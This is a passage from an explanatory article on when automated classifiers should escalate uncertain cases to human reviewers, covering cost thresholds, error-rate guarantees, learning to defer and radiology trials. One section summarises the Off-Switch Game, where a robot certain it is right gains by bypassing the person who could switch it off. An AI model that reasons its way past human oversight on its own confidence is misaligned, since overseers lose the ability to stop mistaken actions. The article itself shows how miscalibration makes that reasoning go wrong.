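Halving the overconfidence from 5 points to 2.5 cuts the extra cost by about three quarters, from 1,250 to 313. Small biases add little cost because they affect only cases near the threshold, where acting and reviewing cost about the same. Overconfidence and underconfidence of 5 points have the same total cost, but overconfidence leads to 50 errors and underconfidence to 500 unnecessary reviews. A manager would notice the extra reviews within a week but might not hear about the errors for months.

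The theorem assumes the same bias at every level of confidence. Real biases vary, and they can't stay constant all the way up to 100%, but only the bias around the threshold affects decisions, so the lender should check calibration there. Biases can also differ between answers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds performed better in its tests on satellite and aerial images.

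Very unequal costs make calibration harder, because they put the threshold where there are few mistakes to learn from. For the Columbia River, Yu and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance that the classifier was wrong. They had 1,195 days of training data, with errors on about 98 of them, and the estimates had to be accurate near 1%. The second model ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but it sent 44% of days to review, at a total cost of 0.567 per day. Chow's rule, applied to the classifier's own confidence, sent 31% of days to review, at a total cost of 0.416. With no review, the total cost was 0.596.

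### Two thresholds and a trade-off curve

A lender that can't put a price on errors can still find out how much accuracy it would gain from more review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a procedure for any system that, like the lender's, makes yes-or-no decisions and sends cases between two thresholds to human review. The procedure assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes.

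Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases, most with probabilities near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. For each pair, they calculated the share of cases that went to review and the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds. The trade-off curve shows the best F1 score available for each amount of review. With 20% of cases going to review, the best F1 was about 0.93, and further review improved it by less and less.

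The returns diminish because a sensible system escalates the most doubtful cases first. At 50% confidence, it takes two reviews on average to prevent one error. At 90% it takes ten, and at 99% a hundred. Yu and colleagues prove that the cost curve always flattens in this way if the system escalates cases in order of expected saving. Under Chow's rule, if an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the lender should stop escalating cases when preventing one more error would take more than 20 reviews.

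Where the review band should sit depends on the goal. If the goal is to get as many decisions right as possible, the band should be centred on 0.5. If it is a high F1 score, the best single cut-off is half the highest F1 the system can reach. For a system that can reach 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, and the review band moves down too.

Muric and Minton also applied the procedure to their company's own system, which decides whether two records refer to the same thing. Its estimated F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to review, because nearly all of its probabilities were extreme. They had no correct answers to check against, so they calculated the F1 from the model's own probabilities, assuming these were calibrated. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* had already shown that the error rate of an optimal system can be calculated directly from how often it rejects.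 If the model is overconfident, though, the curve will overstate the system's performance, so a lender should draw its curve from past cases with known outcomes.

### A threshold set by habit

Developers can also pick a round number. For *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) built a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. It sends a photograph to a person if the system's confidence is below 0.90 or the gap between its two highest probabilities is below 0.10. They chose these cautious thresholds by trial during development and did not optimize them.

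| Confidence | Photographs | Errors | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 | A person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 | A person |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 0 | The system |

The system sent 237 of 270 test photographs to a person and caught two errors. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both with 14 reviews. The gap rule could not have added anything, because a confidence of 0.90 or more always leaves a gap of at least 0.80.

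Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.90 when an error costs ten times as much as a review. At that ratio, the two errors would have cost as much as 20 reviews, so letting the system decide everything would have been cheaper than reviewing 237 photographs. The rule gave a poor threshold because the model was badly underconfident. In the middle group, its average confidence was 80%, but it was right every time.

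However, a threshold of 0.60 is easy to pick after seeing where the errors were, and 223 correct answers in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.3%. At that rate, reviewing the middle group could be justified if a missed defect costs more than about 75 reviews. The photographs were also clean. Mild blur, noise and changes in brightness reduced accuracy from 99% to 88%, so a factory with poor cameras would need more review. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya recommend recalibrating the thresholds on representative data before using the system in production.

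### Harms without an agreed price

Setting a threshold this way depends on knowing the costs, and many harms have no agreed value. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the cost of rejection is hard to state when it is in different units from the cost of an error. A hospital, for instance, would have to weigh missed tumours against hours of a radiologist's time.

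People can also disagree about whose costs count. The lender's figure of 10 for a wrong refusal counts only its own lost profit, but the applicant may lose a business. If the lender raised the figure to 60 to reflect that, it would automatically refuse only applicants whose chance of repaying was below 8%, instead of below 50%. The applicant at 0.45 would get a human review instead of an automatic refusal.

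An organization can instead set the threshold by the number of reviews it can carry out. Franc and colleagues prove that aiming for a target risk or a set coverage leads to the same kind of rule as minimizing total cost, with only the threshold differing. A lender with time for 200 reviews a month can send its underwriters the 200 files with the highest expected loss without estimating what a review costs.

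A lender that caps the number of reviews still implicitly sets a cost per review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that the best rule under a cap on reviews is the same as the best rule for some fixed review cost. Suppose every error costs the lender £5,000 and the most confident decision among the 200 files reviewed has a confidence of 90%. The lender is acting as if a review cost £500, because that file has a 10% chance of a £5,000 error. If the underwriter's time costs £20 per file and a 3% error rate adds £150, a review actually costs £170, and the lender should hire more underwriters.

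An organisation that caps reviews also still has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than another. If the lender in the table above could review only one of the files at 0.45 and 0.91, it would choose the 0.45 file if it ranked them by entropy and the 0.91 file if it ranked them by expected saving. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error. When reviewers could check 20% of the language-model answers in its test, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure as ranking by the value of a review. Ranking by value did better on another measure, but that result depends on the test's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

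Guan and colleagues try to avoid assigning a number to how serious each error is by capping the share of each class that goes to review. On a German credit dataset, they first capped review at 10% of both classes. Raising the cap to 30% for the class whose errors are less serious increased the share of the other class that the classifier recognized from 72% to 99%. But the classifier's overall ability to separate the two classes fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Choosing the caps still means deciding how much one error matters relative to the other.

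Another response is to use a range of costs. Yu and colleagues describe their figure of 100 for a missed warm day as illustrative, and also test values from 1 to 500. If the lender's managers agree only that a wrong approval costs between 50 and 200, the threshold for automatic approval is between 90% and 97.5%. Applicants above 97.5% are approved automatically whatever the exact figure, so the managers only have to agree on how to handle those between 90% and 97.5%. This works less well for wrong refusals. If their cost could be anywhere from 10 to 60, the managers have to agree on how to handle everyone between 8% and 50%.

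An organization can set separate rules for the gravest errors, so that savings elsewhere can't offset them. Lonkar proposes this for software that reads financial documents, where a misplaced decimal point can turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. The software has to meet an error limit for each critical field, such as amounts and account numbers, and good results on other fields can't make up for a failure. The test uses the highest statistically plausible error rate, not the observed one, because a run of correct answers doesn't prove that the risk is zero. After 300 correct account numbers in a row, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

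Irreversible acts need a separate rule for another reason. If reviewers make mistakes, the formula never leads the lender to review everything, however high the cost of an error. With a reviewer error rate of 3%, the threshold approaches 97% as the error cost grows, so the system could still make an irreversible payment on its own at 98% confidence. This happens because the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's in the formula, and at 98% the machine is more reliable. For irreversible payments, the lender can instead require both to agree. If their mistakes were independent, a payment with a 2% chance of being wrong would go through wrongly only 0.06% of the time. The true figure would be higher because reviewers tend to go along with the machine. The reviewer would also block about 3% of sound payments, but the lender can submit those again.

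## Setting the threshold for a target error rate, and the confident errors it misses

Managers who can't agree on what a wrong decision costs may still agree on how many wrong decisions to tolerate. The lender might accept errors in 2% of the decisions its system makes alone. Its developers then look for a threshold that meets this target on held-out cases, past cases that have known outcomes and were left out of the model's training.

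### The risk-coverage curve

Here are ten held-out loan decisions, sorted from most to least confident. In each row, the last two columns give the result if the system decides that case and every case above it, and a person decides the rest.

| Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Decision | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.08 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | 0.14 | Right | 20% | 0% |
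| 97% | 0.19 | Wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 96% | 0.24 | Right | 40% | 25% |
| 94% | 0.33 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 91% | 0.44 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 88% | 0.53 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.72 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 70% | 0.88 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 58% | 0.98 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Researchers call a plot of selective risk against coverage a risk-coverage curve. Here, selective risk is 30% with no escalation. Escalating the three most doubtful cases lowers it to 14%, so a lender with a target of 15% could set the threshold at 0.6 bits.

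Escalating more cases then raises the selective risk. The system keeps the wrong decision at 97% confidence while correct decisions with lower confidence go to a person, so the risk climbs to 33% before it drops to zero. To meet a 10% target, the system could decide only two of the ten cases. If the score had ranked all three errors last, the system could have decided seven cases without a mistake. As Lonkar points out, selective risk need not fall as the threshold tightens, so developers have to measure the curve.

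The curve also allows a fair comparison of two scores, because both can be compared at the same amount of human work. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) drew curves for a network that labels ImageNet photographs. At 60% coverage, selecting by top probability left an error rate of 10%. Selecting by a score based on repeated runs, with random parts of the network switched off, left more than 20%.

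### How many cases a guarantee needs

A low error rate on held-out cases may be luck. If a system's true error rate is 2%, it will still get through 100 decisions without an error 13% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 2%, the lender needs a run of n error-free automatic decisions that would happen no more than 5% of the time at that rate:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 149

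One error raises the requirement to 236 automatic decisions, and two errors to 313. In the lender's example month, the system made 24 errors in 800 automatic decisions, or 3%. At 95% confidence, the lender can claim only that the true rate is below about 4.2%. Lonkar calculates that a stricter limit of 0.1% requires about 2,995 cases without an error. That assumes the cases are independent, but invoices from one supplier's template tend to go wrong together.

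Developers usually test more than one threshold. If they try 20 and keep the one that looks best, it may look best only by chance. A standard correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each is allowed a 0.25% chance, so passing takes 297 error-free decisions instead of 149.

Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the correction small by testing few thresholds. Their method sorts the held-out cases by confidence and tests the middle case's confidence as the threshold. If the highest plausible error rate at that threshold is below the target, the method tries a looser threshold next. Otherwise, it tries a stricter one. With 1,000 held-out cases, the search takes ten tests, and the requirement is 263.

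One study applied guaranteed selective risk, a limit on the error rate among the cases a model decides itself, to deep neural networks. One network sorted small images into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. The method guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, an error rate of at most 1% on the 79% of images the network decided. On a harder set with 100 categories, the network could decide only 21% of the images under a 2% target. Its error rate was 1.2% on the images used to set the threshold and 1.9% on fresh images, so the safety margin below the target was needed. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, but a poor score reduces the share of images the network can decide.

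Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how often a threshold set without a margin meets its target. They used language models to judge which of two summaries people would prefer, and wanted the accepted judgments to match the human majority at least 90% of the time. They ran the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 held-out cases for setting the threshold. When they chose the loosest threshold whose observed error met the target, GPT-4-turbo met it on new cases in only 47.5% of runs. Their method, which uses a statistical test to set the threshold, met it in 90.8% of runs, as designed. Coverage was almost the same (55.7% against 57.7%), although their method also used two cheaper models.

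Their procedure needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because it starts at the strictest one, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. Each test can therefore use the full 5%. For a 2% target, the lender would have to start at a threshold that lets at least 149 cases through, or the first test would fail for lack of data.

### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction builds a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 85%. The system acts on the answer if the set has only one, and a person chooses if there are several.

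Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used this method in KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

1. Before using the robot, the developers collect 400 held-out scenarios. For each one, a language model writes several possible next steps, and software adds "an option not listed here".
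2. The developers label the right option and record the probability that the model gave it.
3. They find the highest cut-off that the right option reached in at least 341 of the 400 scenarios. That is 85% plus a small correction for the sample size.
4. In a new scenario, the set contains every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 25%, the hospital's referral letter A, split evenly between cardiology and neurology, gets a set of two departments and goes to a person. Letter B, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, gets a set of one, and the system routes it. The entropy trigger at 1.2 bits sent letter B to a person and let the system route letter A.

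Letter B still has a 40% chance of going to the wrong department. The 85% guarantee covers all cases, including those a person decides, so it does not limit selective risk. In KnowNo's kitchen tests, the robot acted alone in about a third of scenarios. Under a guarantee that at most 15% of all scenarios fail, if all the failures happened when the robot acted alone, it could be wrong nearly half the time it did so.

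With KnowNo, 87% of the plans in the kitchen tests were right, and the robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios. Without help, 62% were right. A simpler rule, which adds the most likely options to the set until their probabilities reach a fixed total, needed help in 81% of scenarios to do as well. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E, the robot also reached 87% but needed help in 86% of scenarios. The robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the plan but not the arm's execution of it. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly.

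For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues set the cut-off using the lowest probability that the right option received at any step. With a target of 75%, the robot planned 76% of the tasks correctly, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

### KnowNo's successors

Asking a question doesn't help if the robot can't do what the person chooses. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) therefore predict the outcomes of ten possible movements and add "none of the above" to the options. The robot acts if only one movement is left, asks a question if several options are left, and asks a person to take the controls if only "none of the above" is left. When the robot moved a cup, people intervened for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and intervened whenever they chose. When the trigger was disagreement between several models,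 which is also common, people intervened for 16%.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the model checking the movements was overconfident. Suppose a user asks for a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and every predicted movement uses the right-hand hole. The model strongly favours that hole and doesn't account for the possibility that the user is left-handed. It was less overconfident when it first listed the user's possible intentions, with a probability for each. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the planner to produce smaller sets, which reduces requests for help.

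*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) again uses a single threshold, but sets it according to the share of whole tasks allowed to fail. The paper compares several triggers on a simulated robot arm, with a separately trained program acting as the expert.

| Trigger | Decision points with a request for help | Tasks completed |
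| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 62.8% |
| Random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Entropy of the action probabilities | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| Learned score | 49.0% | 72.0% |

The learned score estimates how far the robot's next action is from what the expert would do. The robot completed more tasks with this score than with entropy, and made fewer requests for help. It reached its target completion rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of three models and four task groups, but the targets were modest. On the longest tasks, the target was 40%, and the robot completed 43% while asking for help at 66% of decision points.

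### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, and a judge can be confidently wrong for a trivial reason, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, then averages the two probabilities and calculates the entropy of the average. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 10% when it comes second. The first comparison alone has an entropy of 0.29 bits, but the average, 52.5%, has an entropy of almost 1 bit, so an entropy trigger can catch the confident error.

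For a 10% target, the method adds 0.10 points for each accepted judgment that is right on the held-out cases and subtracts 0.90 for each wrong one. It picks the loosest threshold with a total of at least 1. For a 2% target, 50 right judgments without an error would be enough, compared with the 149 calculated above. Fewer are needed because the guarantee is weaker. The error rate meets the target on average over many possible samples of held-out cases, but a particular sample can give a threshold that misses it. Over 1,000 random splits, the average error among accepted judgments was 9.7% to 9.9%, so close to 10% that many individual splits were probably above it.

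KnowNo's basic guarantee is also an average. Ren and colleagues tightened the cut-off so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the samples they might have drawn. A buyer who hears that a system has a "guaranteed" error rate should ask whether the guarantee is an average across samples or holds for a stated share of them.

Two other designs add a step between an uncertain judgment and human review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have an uncertain judge search the web and try again, and flag the case for human review only if the judge is still uncertain. With one judge and a 20% error target, about 45% of trivia answers needed no search. Each search uses a second threshold, which means many more pairs of thresholds to try, so the paper includes a stricter version that corrects for this. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first builds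 a shortlist that is likely to contain the answer people prefer, then picks one only if a second test certifies the choice.

### Drift

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. According to Lin and colleagues, KnowNo's guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out and new cases together would make no statistical difference.

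Suppose the lender sets its threshold in spring, and a large local employer closes in autumn. Applicants' files look much as they did before, so the model's probabilities, the entropies and the 20% escalation rate hardly change, and the lender's dashboard looks normal. But more of the approved borrowers default, and selective risk rises from 2% to 5%.

Drift can also come from the system itself. Liu and colleagues' robot stores the expert's corrections and looks them up later. The model doesn't change, but the same scene can produce a different action and score, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. They therefore use fresh test tasks to set a new threshold after each memory update. Yuan and colleagues do the same after training their robot on human corrections.

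Repeated certification also needs more data, because every round is another chance of a false pass. If the lender wants 95% confidence that all twelve monthly checks in a year are sound, each check needs 272 error-free decisions instead of 149. The lender can't take these from the underwriters' own decisions, because those cover the cases the system flagged as uncertain, and the lender needs to check the cases it didn't flag.

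### Wrong answers with zero entropy

No threshold can separate confident errors from right answers if both get the same score. Phillips and colleagues studied this problem with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. They tested four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 biomedical questions and 1,000 questions adapted from medical multiple-choice tests. For each question, they used ten sampled answers to compute the entropy and a separate answer to mark as right or wrong.

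Qwen3 4B answered 52% of the trivia questions correctly. Many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because all ten samples had the same meaning. For example, if 300 answers had zero entropy and 45 of them were wrong, the system could get its error rate below 15% only by escalating every answer.

This limits how far a threshold can lower the error rate. For Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, no entropy threshold brought the error rate down to 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions. If a developer had set a stricter target, the actual error rate would have stayed well above it.

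Phillips and colleagues then added a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity just before it answers. They trained it on 700 questions from each set to predict whether the answer would be right. The probe gave Qwen's zero-entropy answers a range of scores, and often scored the wrong ones as riskier.

The table shows how often each score ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one, where 50% is chance. Each cell gives the rate for semantic entropy, then the probe, then the two combined.

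| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Medical tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88 / 81 / 86 | 74 / 67 / 70 | 69 / 64 / 67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84 / 89 / 91 | 72 / 71 / 72 | 65 / 67 / 68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75 / 75 / 79 | 78 / 75 / 76 | 70 / 76 / 79 |
| Ministral 8B | 82 / 75 / 80 | 81 / 76 / 79 | 77 / 57 / 63 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combined score generally improves on entropy alone. Their results support this for the entropy score that takes the least compute, which uses token probabilities. Adding the probe improved that score's ranking in 10 of the 12 combinations. When added to semantic entropy, the probe improved the ranking in only five combinations and worsened it in the other seven. The ranking worsened most for Ministral on the medical tests. The models got only 17% to 23% of those questions right, which made it harder to train a reliable probe. With about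 150 test questions per combination, differences of a few points may be noise.

The probe lowered Ministral's error floor on the biomedical questions. For targets between 5% and 30%, the actual error rate missed the target by an average of 7.1 percentage points with semantic entropy alone and 6.1 with the probe added. Adding the probe to the token-probability score reduced the average miss from 18.7 points to 7.0. Some of the miss may be unrelated to confident errors, because Phillips and colleagues chose each threshold from the observed error on about 150 held-out questions, without a safety margin. Jung and colleagues found that this approach missed the target in about half of their runs with GPT-4-turbo.

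They note that larger models, and models that write long answers or reason through several steps, may behave differently. Larger models do make confident errors. When Jung and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo judge chatbot answers, its confidence differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points, and it was mostly overconfident. GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident too, as described earlier. But neither result is about semantic entropy, so the developer of a larger model has to measure how many zero-entropy errors it makes.

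### Auditing the decisions nobody reviewed

To measure its confident errors, the lender has to check a random sample of the automatic decisions. Waiting for loans to default can take years and leaves out the wrongly refused applicants. Checking only complaints, or only cases just below the threshold, would give a biased estimate.

The smallest audit that can certify an error rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence is 149 files with no errors. At twenty minutes each, that is about 50 hours of work. But a system with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this audit.

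A fairer audit is larger and allows some errors. With about 970 files, the lender can accept up to 12 errors and still be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 2%. A system with a true rate of 1% would then pass about four times in five. Spread over a year, the audit would cover 81 files a month, a tenth of the lender's automatic decisions, and add 27 hours a month to the 67 that underwriters already spend on escalated cases. These figures assume that the auditor is always right. The auditor should decide each file before seeing the system's decision.

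A yearly total would be slow to show drift, so the lender should also check each month's sample. If the error rate stays at 2%, a monthly sample of 81 files will contain five or more errors only about one month in fifty. If the rate jumped to 6%, that would happen in just over half of months, and the lender would probably notice within two months.

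## When a person decides an uncertain case better

The lender's audit measures how often the system is wrong when it decides alone. Whether to escalate a case also depends on how likely the underwriter is to decide it correctly. The threshold formula used the same reviewer error rate for every case, but files that are hard for the model may well be hard for a person too.

### Four kinds of uncertain case

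Escalation helps most when the person has information that the model lacks, as the electrician's underwriter did after asking for the contracts.

Another applicant uploads a payslip so smudged that the monthly income could be £1,300 or £1,800. An underwriter can't read the figure any better than the model can. The lender needs a cleaner copy to see the true figure, and software can request one without taking up an underwriter's time.

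A reviewer can also be less accurate than an uncertain model. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on a form without pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on that form, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

Nobody can know yet whether the café owner, who has even odds, will repay the loan. The lender can offer a smaller loan or ask for security, but a written rule can do that as well as an underwriter can.

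*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, if all mistakes are equally serious and a person's time is free, the system should defer when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. The person's average accuracy is a poor guide to that likelihood. On one set of small photographs, people labelled 95% correctly overall, but 98% of the horses and 91% of the cats. If a model is 94% confident in its label, a person will probably do better than the model on a horse but not on a cat.

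### Putting a number on deference

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine gains by deferring to a person. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but its estimate of what the person wants is uncertain. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off.

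Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so a robot on its own should do nothing, which is worth 0.
- A reviewer who is always right allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.
- A reviewer who errs 20% of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, which is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2.

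Deferring is worth 6 − 14e, where e is the reviewer's error rate, so it is worse than doing nothing when the error rate is above about 43%. A reviewer who is right 55% of the time is more accurate than a coin toss but still does harm, because the bad action loses twice as much as the good one gains.

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Best the robot can do alone | With a perfect reviewer | With a reviewer who errs 20% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
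| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 43% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfect reviewer, and that the advantage of deferring falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the person. This is sometimes sensible, as in their example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

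But the calculation uses the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the robot estimates a 99% chance that the action is good when the true chance is 60%. It will calculate an expected value of 9.7 for acting alone and 7.9 for deferring to the reviewer who errs 20% of the time, so it will act. At the true probability, acting alone loses 2 on average, while deferring gains 3.2. A trigger based on stakes avoids this problem because it ignores the robot's confidence.

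A flat error rate slightly underrates reviewers, who may take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which reviewers make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. With one setting, the reviewer wrongly blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but lets the −20 action through only 12% of the time. The overall error rate is 21%, and deferring is worth 3.4, compared with 3.1 if the reviewer made errors at that rate on both actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the theory to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

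The game also favors human reviewers because the robot is uncertain about what the person wants, and the person is usually the best authority on that. An underwriter has no such authority on whether an electrician will repay a loan.

### Learning to defer

An entropy threshold accounts for the model's uncertainty but not for how likely a person is to get the case wrong. Learning to defer, the method that Madras and colleagues proposed, trains the routing rule on people's errors as well. Developers collect past cases, each with the right answer and the decision a person made. During training, the system can either decide a case or defer it to the person. The model and routing rule are trained to minimize the total of the system's errors on the cases it decides and the person's errors on the cases it defers.

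Madras and colleagues show that the older approach, rejection at a fixed penalty as in Chow's rule, is a special case of their method. The two are equivalent when the person is equally accurate on every case, because deferring then always carries the same penalty.

The table applies both approaches to four loan files, with invented accuracies for the underwriters. An error costs 100 and a review costs 5, so a review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 5 percentage points.

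| File | Model's confidence | Entropy (bits) | Underwriter's chance of being right | Entropy above 0.4 | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electrician, contracts available | 85% | 0.61 | 95% | Escalate | Escalate |
| Smudged payslip | 70% | 0.88 | 70% | Escalate | System decides |
| Seasonal worker, a group underwriters misjudge | 75% | 0.81 | 65% | Escalate | System decides |
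| Café owner | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | Escalate | System decides |

If the system decided all four files, it would make 1.2 errors on average. The entropy trigger sends all four to the underwriter, but the average stays at 1.2 because the underwriter does better than the system on the electrician's file and worse by the same amount on the seasonal worker's. The learned rule sends only one file for review and lowers the average to 1.1.

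A learned rule can also escalate a case that an entropy trigger would miss. Suppose underwriters are right about a certain kind of file 99% of the time because they are good at spotting forged payslips, while the model's confidence is 93%. The entropy is 0.37 bits, which is below the threshold, but the file is still worth reviewing.

The simplest way to decide when a model should defer to a person is to estimate each one's chances of being right separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" to the classifier as an extra output and train everything together, so that a small model can be fitted mainly to the cases people handle less well. They tested this with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on five kinds of image and guessed on the other five. Joint training got 70% right, compared with 62% for separate estimates.

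With labels from real people, the difference was smaller. Joint training was 96.3% accurate, separate estimates 95.1%, and people alone 95.2%. Separate estimates saved work without improving accuracy, since the system decided 79% of the images itself, compared with 52% under joint training. Mozannar and Sontag did not account for people's time in this test, and the comparison would be less favourable to joint training for a lender that did.

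Collecting the data is harder than applying the method. A lender whose underwriters see only escalated files has no record of how well they would decide the others. The random audit would supply some of those decisions, but the lender would still have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default to learn whether the underwriters or the automated system had been right.

### Tests in radiology

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, an early medical example from researchers at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC works with diagnostic software that a hospital can't modify, and the only information it takes from the software is a confidence score for each image. It uses past cases with a known diagnosis and a clinician's recorded opinion to estimate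 whether the software or the clinician does better at each score, and smooths the estimates because cancers are rare. It then sends clinicians the images in the range of scores where clinicians do better.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, with a further opinion if necessary.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
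| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, radiologists made 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The other setting produced about a quarter more false alarms than the radiologists did, because its rate of correct clearances was 95.1% and theirs was 96.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues still treat its rate as no worse than the radiologists', because they allowed a margin of five points.

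Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on tuberculosis screening in Dhaka with five commercial programs, all of which were better than the radiologists on average. Deferring to the radiologists on some cases still improved three of the programs, so a reviewer who is worse overall can help if they make mistakes on different cases. The two strongest programs did not improve. To see whether a better rule might have helped, the researchers trained the rule on the test cases themselves and allowed it to use up to ten separate ranges of scores. This gained almost nothing, so no rule using only the confidence score could have helped much.

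*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) also found no gain from ordinary deferral, in which a learned rule chooses between the software and a radiologist. On 324 chest X-rays, the software got 92.0% of findings right, radiologists 91.9%, and the rule 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the software's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

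That jump is hard to explain. Radiologists with the software's help were right only 92.3% of the time, and a rule that used just the name of the finding did as well as any other. Such a rule could work if accuracy varies widely between findings, but then choosing between the software and an unaided radiologist should have helped too. Sun and colleagues suspect that the ordinary rule overfitted. They also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, so the result needs repeating on more images.

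Dutch researchers tested an entropy trigger in 2025 on 41,469 past screening examinations. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the software decided only when its prediction was confident, and two radiologists read the rest. Healthcare in Europe reports that this approach found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to having two radiologists read everything. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* notes that radiologists still read 61.9% of the examinations, and that the software came close to their accuracy only on the cases where it was certain. This supports the trigger's premise that people decide uncertain cases better, at least for this program. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study, one of the researchers said "We're not there yet" about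 letting software send women home without a radiologist.

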